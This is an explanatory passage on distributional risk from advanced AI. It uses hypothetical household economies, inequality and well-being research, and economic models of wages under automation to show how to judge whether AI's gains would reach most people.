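# Distributional risk from advanced AI: how to judge whether the gains would reach most people

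## What distributional risk from AI means

Distributional risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that powerful AI leaves most people worse off, or shut out of its gains, even though no extinction or collapse occurs. A technology can make a country much richer without making most of its people richer, as a small example shows.

Suppose a country of 100 households has a total income of $10 million a year. Wages make up $6 million of that, and every household earns the same wage, $60,000. The other $4 million is profit, rent and interest, and it all goes to the ten households that own the country's businesses, land and machines, which brings their income to $460,000 each. Over some years, AI raises total income fivefold, to $50 million in dollars of unchanged purchasing power. But machines take over most paid work, and the wage bill drops to $4 million. The 90 households that live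 on wages alone now have $40,000 each, a third less than before, while each owner household has $4.64 million.

Most people in this country are poorer, even though the economy has had the best run in its history, nobody has been killed, and no machine has seized control. The definition also covers a case in which their income stayed at $60,000 while the economy grew fivefold, so that they neither lost nor gained, though people differ on how bad that would be.

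The example also suggests why opinions on the risk differ so widely. Bringing the 90 households back to their old income would take $1.8 million a year, less than 4% of what the owners now receive from their capital. Growth makes this transfer affordable, but it does not determine whether anyone would make it, or for how long.

### The promise of abundance

The people who build the technology mostly promise the opposite. The fullest version of that promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei writes that within five to ten years of its arrival, "powerful AI" could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and, in a "dream scenario", bring economic growth of 20% a year to the developing world. Growth at that rate multiplies an economy about sixfold in a decade. He estimates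 that it would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's present level.

The essay is more guarded about distribution than its reputation suggests. Amodei, one of the people most optimistic about AI, was less confident that it could fix inequality than that it could invent new technologies, because economies face human constraints that laboratories do not. He expected markets and voters in rich countries to spread new medicines widely, and thought inequality of wealth the harder problem. By June 2026 that problem had become a central concern for him. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where, as in the 100-household country, the difficulty is letting everyone share in growth rather than producing it.

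Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the promise of AI in terms of access. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets three goals for the company, including speeding up the economy "while working to ensure the gains are widely shared" and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, meaning an AI with roughly human ability in all areas. Altman and Pachocki concede that a good outcome will not come automatically, and they reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous. An earlier OpenAI statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, acknowledged that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change.

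Access to AI is not income, and the word "abundance" tends to obscure the difference. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar uses "abundance" to mean intelligence that keeps getting more capable and more affordable, and gives the example of an 80% price cut on one of the company's models. Cheap AI benefits people, above all those who can sell what they make with it. But a household whose wages have fallen by $20,000 because the same cheap AI now does the job will not recover that loss through cheaper software.

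Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the boldest promise. He has long predicted a "universal high income", which he contrasts with the more modest universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-run outcome, according to Hilotin's Gulf News report, *Elon Musk*. He returned to the theme at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, which Sina covered in *马斯克再画饼！比起末日 AI、机器人更可能带来全民高收入* (2026). Three days later, he changed the phrase to "universal epic income" and said it was five to ten years away, according to Gioino's *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (2026).

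How the income would reach people is less clear. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces an April post in which Musk said that the federal government should send out cheques, and that these would not cause inflation because the output of AI and robots would far exceed the growth of the money supply. When an interviewer asked him in December where the average person would get the buying power, Musk replied that people could rent the robots. A driver could run 20 self-driving cars, or a contractor 20 robots, and earn about 20 times as much. That works for one driver, but if every driver does it and passengers do not want 20 times as many rides, either fares collapse or most drivers have no customers. Gioino notes that Musk did not address what happens to those left without work.

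Carl Rhodes, a business professor writing for UTS, a university in Sydney, argued in September 2026 that the technology billionaires do not seriously explain what political mechanisms would turn technological abundance into shared abundance. This is a fair criticism of the December version of Musk's forecast, but only partly fair of the April version, in which Musk at least says who would pay. It does not apply to Amodei, who suggests in his June essay that long-term income support could be funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, with universal capital accounts as another option.

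### The terms the assessment needs

Economists divide a country's total income into the labour share, which people receive as wages, and the capital share, which owners receive as profit, rent and interest. In the 100-household country the labour share starts at 60% and ends at 8%.

Mean income is total income divided by the number of households, while median income is the income of the household in the middle. When the 90 households' incomes fall to $40,000, the mean rises from $100,000 to $500,000, so a government could truthfully announce that average income had gone up fivefold.

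The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For a country with two income groups, it equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. The ten owners begin with 46% of income and are 10% of households, which gives a Gini of 0.36.

These measures can point in different directions. The table adds a second possible future, in which total income also grows fivefold but wages double.

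| | Before AI | After AI, wages fall | After AI, wages double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Labour share | 60% | 8% | 24% |
| Mean household income | $100,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Median household income | $60,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

In both futures, the labour share drops steeply, inequality rises sharply and mean income is the same. Only the median shows whether most people have become poorer or had their income double. A falling labour share or a rising Gini therefore doesn't prove that most people are losing, nor does a rising mean prove that they are gaining.

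Machines and workers are gross complements if more machines raise the labour share, and gross substitutes if more machines lower it. If a country doubles its stock of machines and the labour share rises from 60% to 65%, the two are complements; if it falls to 50%, they are substitutes. Substitution in this sense does not necessarily lower total wages, which equal the labour share multiplied by total income and so fall only when the share shrinks by a larger factor than income grows. If income grew fivefold, the labour share in the example would have to drop from 60% to below 12% before total wages fell. Amodei thinks AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology, which makes a fall of that size easier to imagine, though not certain.

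The remaining terms concern the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do, though usage varies on whether that includes physical work. Amodei dislikes the term, and his 2024 essay instead describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies, but has no body beyond the machines it can control through a computer. It could design a building and keep the contractor's books, but the contractor would still need bricklayers. Under full automation, machines can do every task production needs, including laying the bricks and repairing the robots that lay them, so human labour is no longer required. Transformative AI is a looser label for AI whose economic effect matches or exceeds that of the industrial revolution, which could happen well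 before full automation.

The gap between AGI and full automation matters because human work may keep its value during that period. Amodei's argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that even if machines do everything better, it is still profitable to employ people where the machines' advantage is smallest. While AI handles 90% of a job, he expects the other 10% to expand and keep almost everyone employed at higher pay. In the long run, however, he writes that AI will be so capable and cheap that this reasoning "will no longer apply", and society will have to rethink how the economy works.

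### The boundary with catastrophe

A loss to most people counts as distributional when people who were still in a position to decide could have left most of the population better off by dividing the same output differently. In the 100-household country, they could have done this at a cost of $1.8 million a year. Most people would also lose from human extinction, an AI takeover (in which AI systems end human control over the world) or an economic collapse, but these are not distributional risks. After extinction nobody remains to divide the output, and after an AI takeover humans no longer make the decision. After a collapse there is too little to divide. If total income fell from $10 million to $4 million and the country split it equally, every household would have $40,000, the same as the typical household in the bad AI future, but no division of $4 million could give all 100 households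 their old $60,000.

If a few owners could control obedient AI, distribution has to be assessed separately from alignment, because success at alignment does not determine whom the AI obeys. Some people who expect superintelligent AI would still regard distribution as a side issue, because they think the future is close to all-or-nothing: humanity either fails to align AI with its intentions and loses control for good, or succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against that view. It foresees enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, but it lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

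Distinguishing the risks also helps with policy, because a remedy for one can worsen another. In the Windows on Theory post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways AI could go badly into overlapping families. They include catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power among a few humans, which includes a split into a "permanent underclass and overclass". Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties may reduce misuse, but the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely.

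In one borderline case, a small group gains lasting control of AI and the state, and everyone else receives a generous income but has no further say in anything. Most people would have gained in income, but Barak would still not call this a good future, even with everyone materially well off. People without influence would also be unable to restore the income if the group stopped paying it. It is best to include a permanent loss of influence for most people in the assessment but list it separately, so that readers who care only about living standards can leave it out and those who regard it as a catastrophe can see how much of the total it makes up.

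### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is advancing fast enough to make these distinctions matter in practical politics. Within four years, according to Amodei, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. One OpenAI model has refuted a geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years. OpenAI counts more than a billion active users and over two million businesses, and it believes AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Automation of physical work is further behind, and Tesla began early production of its Optimus humanoid robot only in October 2026. Politicians and companies have started to propose remedies. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, called for a UBI to cushion job losses from AI. In April OpenAI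 proposed a public wealth fund and fast-response safety nets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), and Anthropic followed in June with a policy framework on job displacement. The Express Tribune's *AI and widening wealth gap* (2026) quotes Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, calling AI "a source of divergence within countries and across countries". Legislatures can take several years to act, and on the timetable these companies expect, AI will change the problem again in about that time.

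Assessing the risk starts with defining what counts as a bad outcome for most people. The next step is to work out what would happen to wages, who would own the returns, whether those in power would keep sharing them, and how much harm the transition years would cause. The remaining steps are to compare ways to share the gains, estimate how likely a bad outcome is, and weigh that risk against the promised abundance.

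## Deciding what counts as a bad outcome for most people

Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether the result is bad. An assessor therefore has to choose which part of people's lives counts (the standard) and what situation to compare it with (the baseline). Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that before measuring anything, an assessor should also state whose lives count, over what period, and by what rule of distribution.

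### Three futures for 100 households

In another hypothetical country of 100 households, 90 have an income of 1 unit a year each and ten have 5 each, for a total of 140. In future A, AI multiplies output by five and the 90 get 1.2 units each. In future B, output grows by only 50%, but the 90 get 1.5 each. In future C, output is again multiplied by five, but the 90 drop to 0.8 each. In all three futures, the other ten households receive the rest and prices stay the same.

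| | Today | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 140 | 700 | 210 | 700 |
| Mean income | 1.4 | 7 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Income of each of the 90 (the median) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Income of each of the ten | 5 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 62.8 |
| Top tenth's share | 36% | 85% | 36% | 90% |

Mean income is the same in A and C, and far lower in B. Median income is highest in B, followed by A and then C, where it is lower than today. The top tenth's share stays at its current level in B but is higher in A and C, by almost the same amount. An assessor who looked only at mean income would therefore choose C over B, even though nine in ten households would be poorer as a result. An assessor who looked only at the top tenth's share would see little difference between A and C, even though most people gain 20% in A and lose 20% in C.

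### What to measure

Absolute income, meaning what a household can buy, is the most obvious standard. Almost every moral view gives it some weight, and statistical offices already collect the data. By this standard A is good, B is better and C is bad.

An assessor could instead look at relative share. In A, the 90 households' share of total income falls from 64% to 15%. By this standard that is a disaster, even though each household can buy more. The choice of standard can decide the assessment before any evidence is considered. Trammell and Patel, who revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's work on inequality with AGI in mind, conclude that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality. If they are right, full automation is likely to be a bad outcome by relative share, but whether it would be one by absolute income remains an open question.

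Security of income matters because households have rent to pay every month. A family that gets 1.2 units every year and a family that gets 2.4 one year and nothing the next have the same average income, but the second may lose its home. Income is also more secure when it comes from a legally guaranteed pension than from an allowance that a company or parliament can cancel at short notice.

Political standing means having enough influence to change the rules, including those about income. Status and purpose mean having a respected place among other people and something worthwhile to do. The table has no information on either. The 90 households in A might have jobs and vote, or they might live on an allowance with little to do and no political power.

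Economists who combine all the standards into a single index assume that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Ruan thinks that it cannot below certain critical thresholds, so no amount of extra income would compensate people for losing control over their own lives. Since readers will disagree about this, it is better to report the standards separately.

The most useful main standard is the median household's absolute income after taxes and transfers, provided the household can count on it from year to year. Relative share, political standing and the loss of work can then be reported separately. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and risk-averse people may judge the same results more severely, but those judgments belong in the final weighing.

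### What to compare it with

Today's income is the simplest baseline because it is known, but it ignores the fact that incomes usually rise over time. If the 90 households would have gained 1.3% a year without AI, they would have had about 1.3 units each after 20 years. Compared with that, A is a loss of 8% rather than a gain of 20%, B is still a gain, of about 15%, and C is a loss of 38%.

The trend without AI is closer to what people mean when they ask whether AI made them worse off, but nobody can observe it. An assessor who expects ageing populations to slow growth might put the figure at 1.1, and then A counts as a success again. When the verdict depends on such a guess, the assessor should give a verdict for more than one trend.

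A third possible baseline is a fair share of what AI makes possible. Its supporters can point out that AI models are trained on the writing of millions of people and build on decades of publicly funded research, so the owners of AI companies did not create the gains alone. But people disagree about what is fair. In A, keeping the old proportions would give each of the 90 households 5 units, while an equal split would give each of them 7. By the old proportions, B looks fair if the households' shares are measured against B's own output of 210 units, but it falls well short if the same technology could have produced 700.

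Distributional risk covers people who end up worse off and people who are shut out of the gains, and the two groups need different baselines. An assessor can identify the first group by comparing their outcomes with the trend without AI. For the second, the assessor can calculate what share they received of the gain that proportional growth would have brought them. In A, the 90 households gained 0.2 units, which is 5% of the 4 units they would have gained under proportional growth. Any cut-off for counting people as shut out, such as a quarter or a tenth, is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it lets readers dispute it.

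The choice of population can also reverse the answer. The same AI could produce B in the country that owns the data centres and C in a country whose call centres lose their customers.

### Inequality when everyone is rich

Suppose output grows much more than in A, rising a hundredfold. The 90 households get 10 units each, and the other ten get 1,310 each. Everyone is at least ten times richer than today, but the top tenth gets 94% of all income. People who care about AI's effects disagree sharply about whether this would be a bad outcome.

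The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would not have objected to the inequality itself. *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, Rondel's critical review of Frankfurt's *On Inequality* (2015), explains that Frankfurt thought the proper concern is whether everyone has enough, a view he called the "doctrine of sufficiency". By "enough" he meant the point at which a person can reasonably be content without having more money, which is more than bare survival. If 10 units a year reaches that point, it is irrelevant that someone else has 1,310. Frankfurt could still object if the rich used their money to buy elections, but he would be objecting to that use of the money rather than to the inequality.

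Optimists about AI often add that a small share of a vast economy would be enough for everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander allows that even a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let the poor "live like kings". The arithmetic supports this if the standard is absolute income. In C, less than 3% of the ten rich households' income would bring the other 90 back to their starting incomes, but restoring the original income shares would take about 60%. The argument therefore works only for people who already accept something like Frankfurt's view.

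#### Relative deprivation

One reply to Frankfurt is that people suffer from having less than others, however much they have. The best-known evidence is Erzo Luttmer's 2005 study of Americans, which found that among people with the same income, those in better-paid areas were less happy. According to *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2017), the loss of happiness when neighbours earned more was as large as the gain from a similar rise in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that a pay rise for everybody would make nobody happier, and most of the abundance from AI would be wasted.

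Later work makes that reading doubtful. Ifcher and colleagues used survey answers from 456,719 Americans in 2011 and 2012. People reported higher well-being when their own ZIP code was richer and lower well-being when the wider metropolitan area was richer. But the metropolitan-area link disappeared, or even reversed, once the researchers accounted for the cost of living and for public goods such as safe streets and parks. High rent, rather than envy, may therefore explain some of the lower well-being. The study cannot prove this, because people choose where to live. The ZIP code finding also had an exception, since poor people in poor ZIP codes reported lower well-being when their close neighbours were richer.

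Comparing incomes hurts people in some settings. When Norway put its tax records online, anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, found that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Part of the widening could come from richer people feeling better rather than poorer people feeling worse.

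*Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised survey experiment with about 6,600 Finns aged 35 to 45. Some were told where their income ranked within a single group, such as people with the same education or everyone in the country. Learning their rank in a narrow group strongly affected how satisfied people were with their income, and had a weaker, less certain effect on their life satisfaction. Learning their national rank made no significant difference. When participants could choose which ranking to see, most preferred a narrow group, with their own occupation the most popular choice. People may therefore be less bothered by a distant trillionaire than by a colleague who earns 10% more.

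The size of the income gap may also matter less to well-being than a person's rank. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, analysed answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In most countries, a person's income rank within their country predicted well-being better than the amount they earned or measures of how far ahead richer people were. The top rank was associated with well-being about one point higher on a ten-point scale than the bottom rank. In the countries with the most civic engagement, this association was about 80% smaller.

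If only rank mattered, futures A, B and C would be equally good for the 90 households, because they rank below the same ten in each. Growth also cannot raise everyone's rank, since one person can rise only if another falls. Rank is therefore a poor standard for judging a whole society's future, but it helps identify people who would feel a loss, such as an accountant who drops from the top fifth to the middle. The finding also depends on how the data are analysed. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues removed their controls for differences between countries, absolute income mattered again, probably because richer countries have better services. Rank was also no longer significant after they adjusted incomes for household size.

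The broadest evidence supports Frankfurt's view. A meta-analysis by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 studies with over 11 million participants and found that living in a more unequal area had an average effect of about zero on well-being and mental health, according to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). But inequality was associated with worse mental health among people on low incomes, and with lower well-being where inflation was high. About 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias, though the team had more confidence in the null results than in the negative ones, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*.

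Together, these studies give little reason to think that a wide gap makes materially comfortable people miserable. But they do not cover anything like A or C. In no country today does the top tenth receive 85% of all income, and in every country studied most people could still hope to earn more by working.

#### Goods that stay scarce

A stronger reply to Frankfurt concerns goods that no machine can make more of. AI might make food, medicine and software nearly free, but it cannot add land to the centre of Paris. Ruan also lists energy, minerals, human attention and positional goods among the things that may stay scarce. Positional goods, such as first place in a competition, are valuable because other people do not have them.

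When the supply of a good is fixed, as with land, a household's share of total income matters more than its income. Suppose all 100 households rent land and spend a fifth of their income on it. Today the 90 use 64% of the land, because they have 64% of the income. In A they have 15% of the income and get 15% of the land, so each has a plot about a quarter of its former size, even though each has more of everything that factories make.

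This is probably too pessimistic. Ten households may not want 85% of the land, builders can add floors, and cheap self-driving transport could make distant places more convenient. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old art to soar in value, but does not think it especially bad if some people own more prestige goods than others. That view is reasonable for a Vermeer but less so for a flat near one's parents, because a family that moves three hours away from them will feel the loss even if it envies no one.

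#### Dependence on owners

The remaining objection concerns power. If the 90 households live on money that the ten choose to give them, their comfort lasts only as long as the ten remain generous. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a position like this domination, and holds that people in it are unfree even when the master is kind. Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that ordinary people have real power while they produce a country's wealth and defend it, and that it is unclear how they would protect their rights once nobody needed them for either.

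Frankfurt's view does not account well for power, because whether people have enough next year depends partly on who has power this year. The essay Alexander was responding to describes even the best case as a richer, more static and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but there is no social mobility. Whether that society would last depends on its institutions, so knowing everyone's current income would not be enough to tell.

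An assessor can therefore give relative share a modest weight for the unhappiness it causes directly, and a larger weight as a warning that most people may be losing access to goods in fixed supply and to political influence.

### Work as a source of meaning

People with a secure income and a vote could still lose something when they lose their jobs, because a monthly payment replaces only the wage. Sterri lists meaning, mastery, belonging and status as other losses. Ruan adds that work structures time, builds skills and gives people bargaining power.

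The evidence on unemployment suggests that the loss is large. In the survey data from 109 countries, unemployed people rated their lives 0.58 points lower than full-time employees with the same income and income rank. That is more than half the difference in ratings between people at the bottom and the top of the income distribution. Part of the gap may exist because unhappy or unwell people are more likely to lose their jobs, although the researchers accounted for health problems.

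But people who were neither working nor looking for a job scored only 0.08 points below full-time employees, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Part-time workers who did not want more hours rated their lives slightly higher than full-time employees did, while those who wanted a full-time job rated theirs lower. Having little paid work seems to hurt people mainly when they want more of it.

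Retired people are the most encouraging case. Sterri notes that many of them already live on a kind of basic income and report being happier than people who work. He prefers the explanation that nobody expects them to work and their friends have stopped too, so not working is no longer a sign of failure or a reason to worry about the future. Another explanation is that they have earned their leisure. He adds that young people, many of whom do not work either, are also happier than people in mid-career. This is weaker evidence, because a 20-year-old differs from a 45-year-old in much more than employment.

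Whether life after AI would feel like unemployment or retirement depends on the circumstances in which people stop working. A retiree has a legal right to a pension and a career to look back on. A 30-year-old translator whose clients have switched to AI has neither, and may have to prove every month that she is looking for work. If most of her friends still have jobs, she will suffer as unemployed people do now. If nearly everyone has stopped working and the payments are secure, her position is closer to a pensioner's, though no country has tried this with people who never had a career.

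The loss of meaning could therefore be worst when automation is partial, so an assessor should not assume that it grows steadily with the number of jobs lost. The assessor also should not multiply the 0.58-point figure by the whole adult population, because it comes from societies in which most adults work.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat growth in GDP per head, which is a mean, as the typical person's gain. This error makes A and C look equally good.

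GDP can also understate people's gains. Ruan points out that a digital good can benefit people enormously and still cost almost nothing once it is plentiful. If a free AI doctor replaces a $100 appointment, GDP may fall even though the patient is better off. An assessor should count such benefits as gains for the people who receive them.

Ignoring price changes is just as serious a mistake. The table assumed constant prices, but if everyone spends a fifth of their income on a fixed amount of land, rents rise fivefold when total income does. A household in A that used to pay 0.2 units for its plot and 0.8 for everything else would now need 1.8 units to live as before, and it has 1.2. The prices of everything else would have to fall by three quarters for it to afford what it used to buy. An official price index may not show this, because statisticians usually weight goods by total spending,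 and the ten richest households in A could do most of the spending.

Median income can rise even when most households lose income, because the household in the middle may be a different one. Suppose three households have incomes of 1, 2 and 10, and these change to 5, 1.9 and 9. The median rises from 2 to 5, but two of the three households have lost income. Where the data allow it, an assessor should follow the same people over time.

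Some forecasts include only wages, so they can miss gains from transfers. If the 90 households in C also received a transfer of 0.5 units each, they would have 1.3 units and be better off than today, even though their wages had fallen. The opposite mistake is to count promised transfers that no law provides for.

Finally, people often change the baseline in the middle of an argument. An AI company could truthfully say that its technology made the typical family 20% richer in A. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that the family missed out on 95% of its proportional share of the growth. They agree on every number, but they will keep arguing until they notice that the company is comparing A with today, while the critic is comparing it with an outcome where the family gets its proportional share.

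## Working out what happens to wages

Total wages equal the labour share multiplied by total output, so if the share falls from 60% to 10%, output has to grow sixfold to keep total wages the same. That takes about 90 years at 2% annual growth, 15 years at 13% and seven years at 30%. If the share reaches 10% sooner than that, total wages fall below their starting level and stay there until output has grown sixfold.

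The 60% is a round number. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) puts employees' wages and benefits at 51.4% of US gross domestic income, down from 58% in 1980. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) has figures for private business that imply a labour share of 58% in 2023. If labour's share fell from 51.4% to 10%, output would have to grow about fivefold to keep total pay at the same level.

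The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict wages, but it can be used to find forecasts that are inconsistent with each other. For example, combining a labour share of 10% from a forecast of full automation with a cautious economist's forecast of 2% annual growth implies that wages will fall by three quarters within 20 years. Neither forecaster expects that, because the automation that shrinks the labour share also speeds up growth. An assessor therefore needs a model in which automation affects both the labour share and growth.

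### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built such a model. They divide all work into very small tasks, such as adding two numbers or reading a student's facial expression, and rank them by complexity, which they mostly take to mean the computing power a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises every year, and only people can do the rest. Households save, and their savings pay for more capital, which here means machines of every kind.

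The tasks are complements. A university course needs both slides and someone to answer questions, and doubling the slides does not make up for unanswered questions. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below one for complements and zero if extra work on one task cannot make up at all for a shortage of another.

Automation then affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, one unit of labour, K units of machinery and a fraction *a* of tasks that machines can do, the model reduces to two formulas:

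output = 1 ÷ [*a*²/K + (1 − *a*)²]

wage = [output × (1 − *a*)]²

The table applies them to an economy with four units of machinery.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Wages more than double at first and peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks. They then fall while output is still rising, and reach their lowest level at 80%. At that point so few tasks need a person that labour is no longer scarce. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the equivalent machine costs. From 80% onwards the formulas no longer apply, and the wage stays at 1.

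More machinery delays the fall in wages. With nine units instead of four, the wage is 3.24 when machines can do 80% of tasks, and it does not drop to 1 until they can do 90%. Under full automation, however, the wage is 1 no matter how much machinery there is, because a worker adds only as much output as one more machine would.

Whether wages can rise forever therefore depends on whether the hard tasks ever run out. Suppose the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a steady percentage each year but never reaches zero. People concentrate on those tasks while more and more machinery handles the others, so human work stays scarce. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep rising as long as the fraction shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest at 9%. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so workers get richer while their share of output shrinks.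 Above 18%, automation outpaces the saving that funds new machinery, and wages collapse. These thresholds depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that wages collapse if automation is too fast.

Alternatively, human abilities may have a ceiling, since a brain can do only so much computing. In that case, within a finite time machines can do every task people can, and no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing.

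#### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths, each starting with a labour share of 66% and machines that can do 61% of tasks. They took the dates for AGI from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it would arrive in five to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise almost in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
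| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, but a long tail of human-only tasks remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year nine |

In the model's units, the wage falls from 1.40, the level implied by the starting values, to 0.5 after full automation. The same proportional fall would take a worker's pay from $60,000 to about $21,000 while output grew by 18% a year.

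These scenarios are illustrations and do not show that Hinton's dates are right. The bout of automation looks most like late 2026, when AI is spreading quickly through office work and robots lag behind. In that scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds enough machinery to make workers scarce again, but someone who loses most of their pay for six years may lose their home before then.

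Changes to the model affect wages at least as much as the dates do. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, because the fixed resource holds back the growth of capital. Automating research pushes wages up instead, because new technology makes both workers and machines more productive. Wages then start rising again after the collapse, although productivity would have to grow 2.8-fold to bring them back to where they began. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely, but they do not model them together.

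In a model where workers have different skills, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns what it would cost to have a machine do their work. The average wage could then rise while the median falls.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and ever more computing power, or compute. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so an economy that keeps expanding needs more and more of it. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

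In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because any part that relied only on people would hold back everything else. People can still do such work alongside machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. But no worker can earn more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing a bookkeeper takes $25 of compute an hour, she cannot earn more than $25 an hour, however rich the country becomes. If better software halves the compute needed, her limit drops to $12.50. The limit also applies to supplementary work, since employers would automate it if it paid more.

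Because the amount of compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, the labour share tends to zero, though this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. At the lower figure, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. By his formula, computers would need nine times that to push the labour share down to 10%, or about 700,000 times the 10²¹ he cites. If capacity doubled every year, that would take just under 20 years. But the formula gives an upper limit on the labour share, and the share would fall sooner if AI needed much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

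Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because a representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market has to pay them at least that much. But "before AGI" in this proof means an economy with no compute, where the wage is 1 (the first row of the table above). Korinek and Suh's wage after full automation is also 1, so the two results are consistent. Today's wages are higher than that because people already work with a great deal of machinery. Wages could therefore fall by more than half from today's level without contradicting Restrepo's proof. His remark that average wages "are higher in a post-AGI world" does not mean they would be higher than today's.

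The guarantee also covers only workers as a whole, so some could still lose heavily. And it fails if land or energy is scarce, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of these resources, and adds that wages and land rents combined would rise even if it didn't. But tenants who own no land could still be worse off.

How wages reach their long-run level depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can, and pay can drop suddenly. It always drops when machines become able to do the last task that a group of workers can do.

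### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) accepts that machines may one day do everything but expects the change to be slow. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. A computer solves equations instantly, but a person still decides which equations to solve. Jones calls such tasks weak links because they limit the strength of the whole chain. The idea goes back at least to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied a related idea to AI, suggesting that growth may depend on what is essential yet hard to improve.

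Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. If tasks that account for a fraction *s* of GDP become free and unlimited, GDP is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) to the power of σ ÷ (1 − σ)

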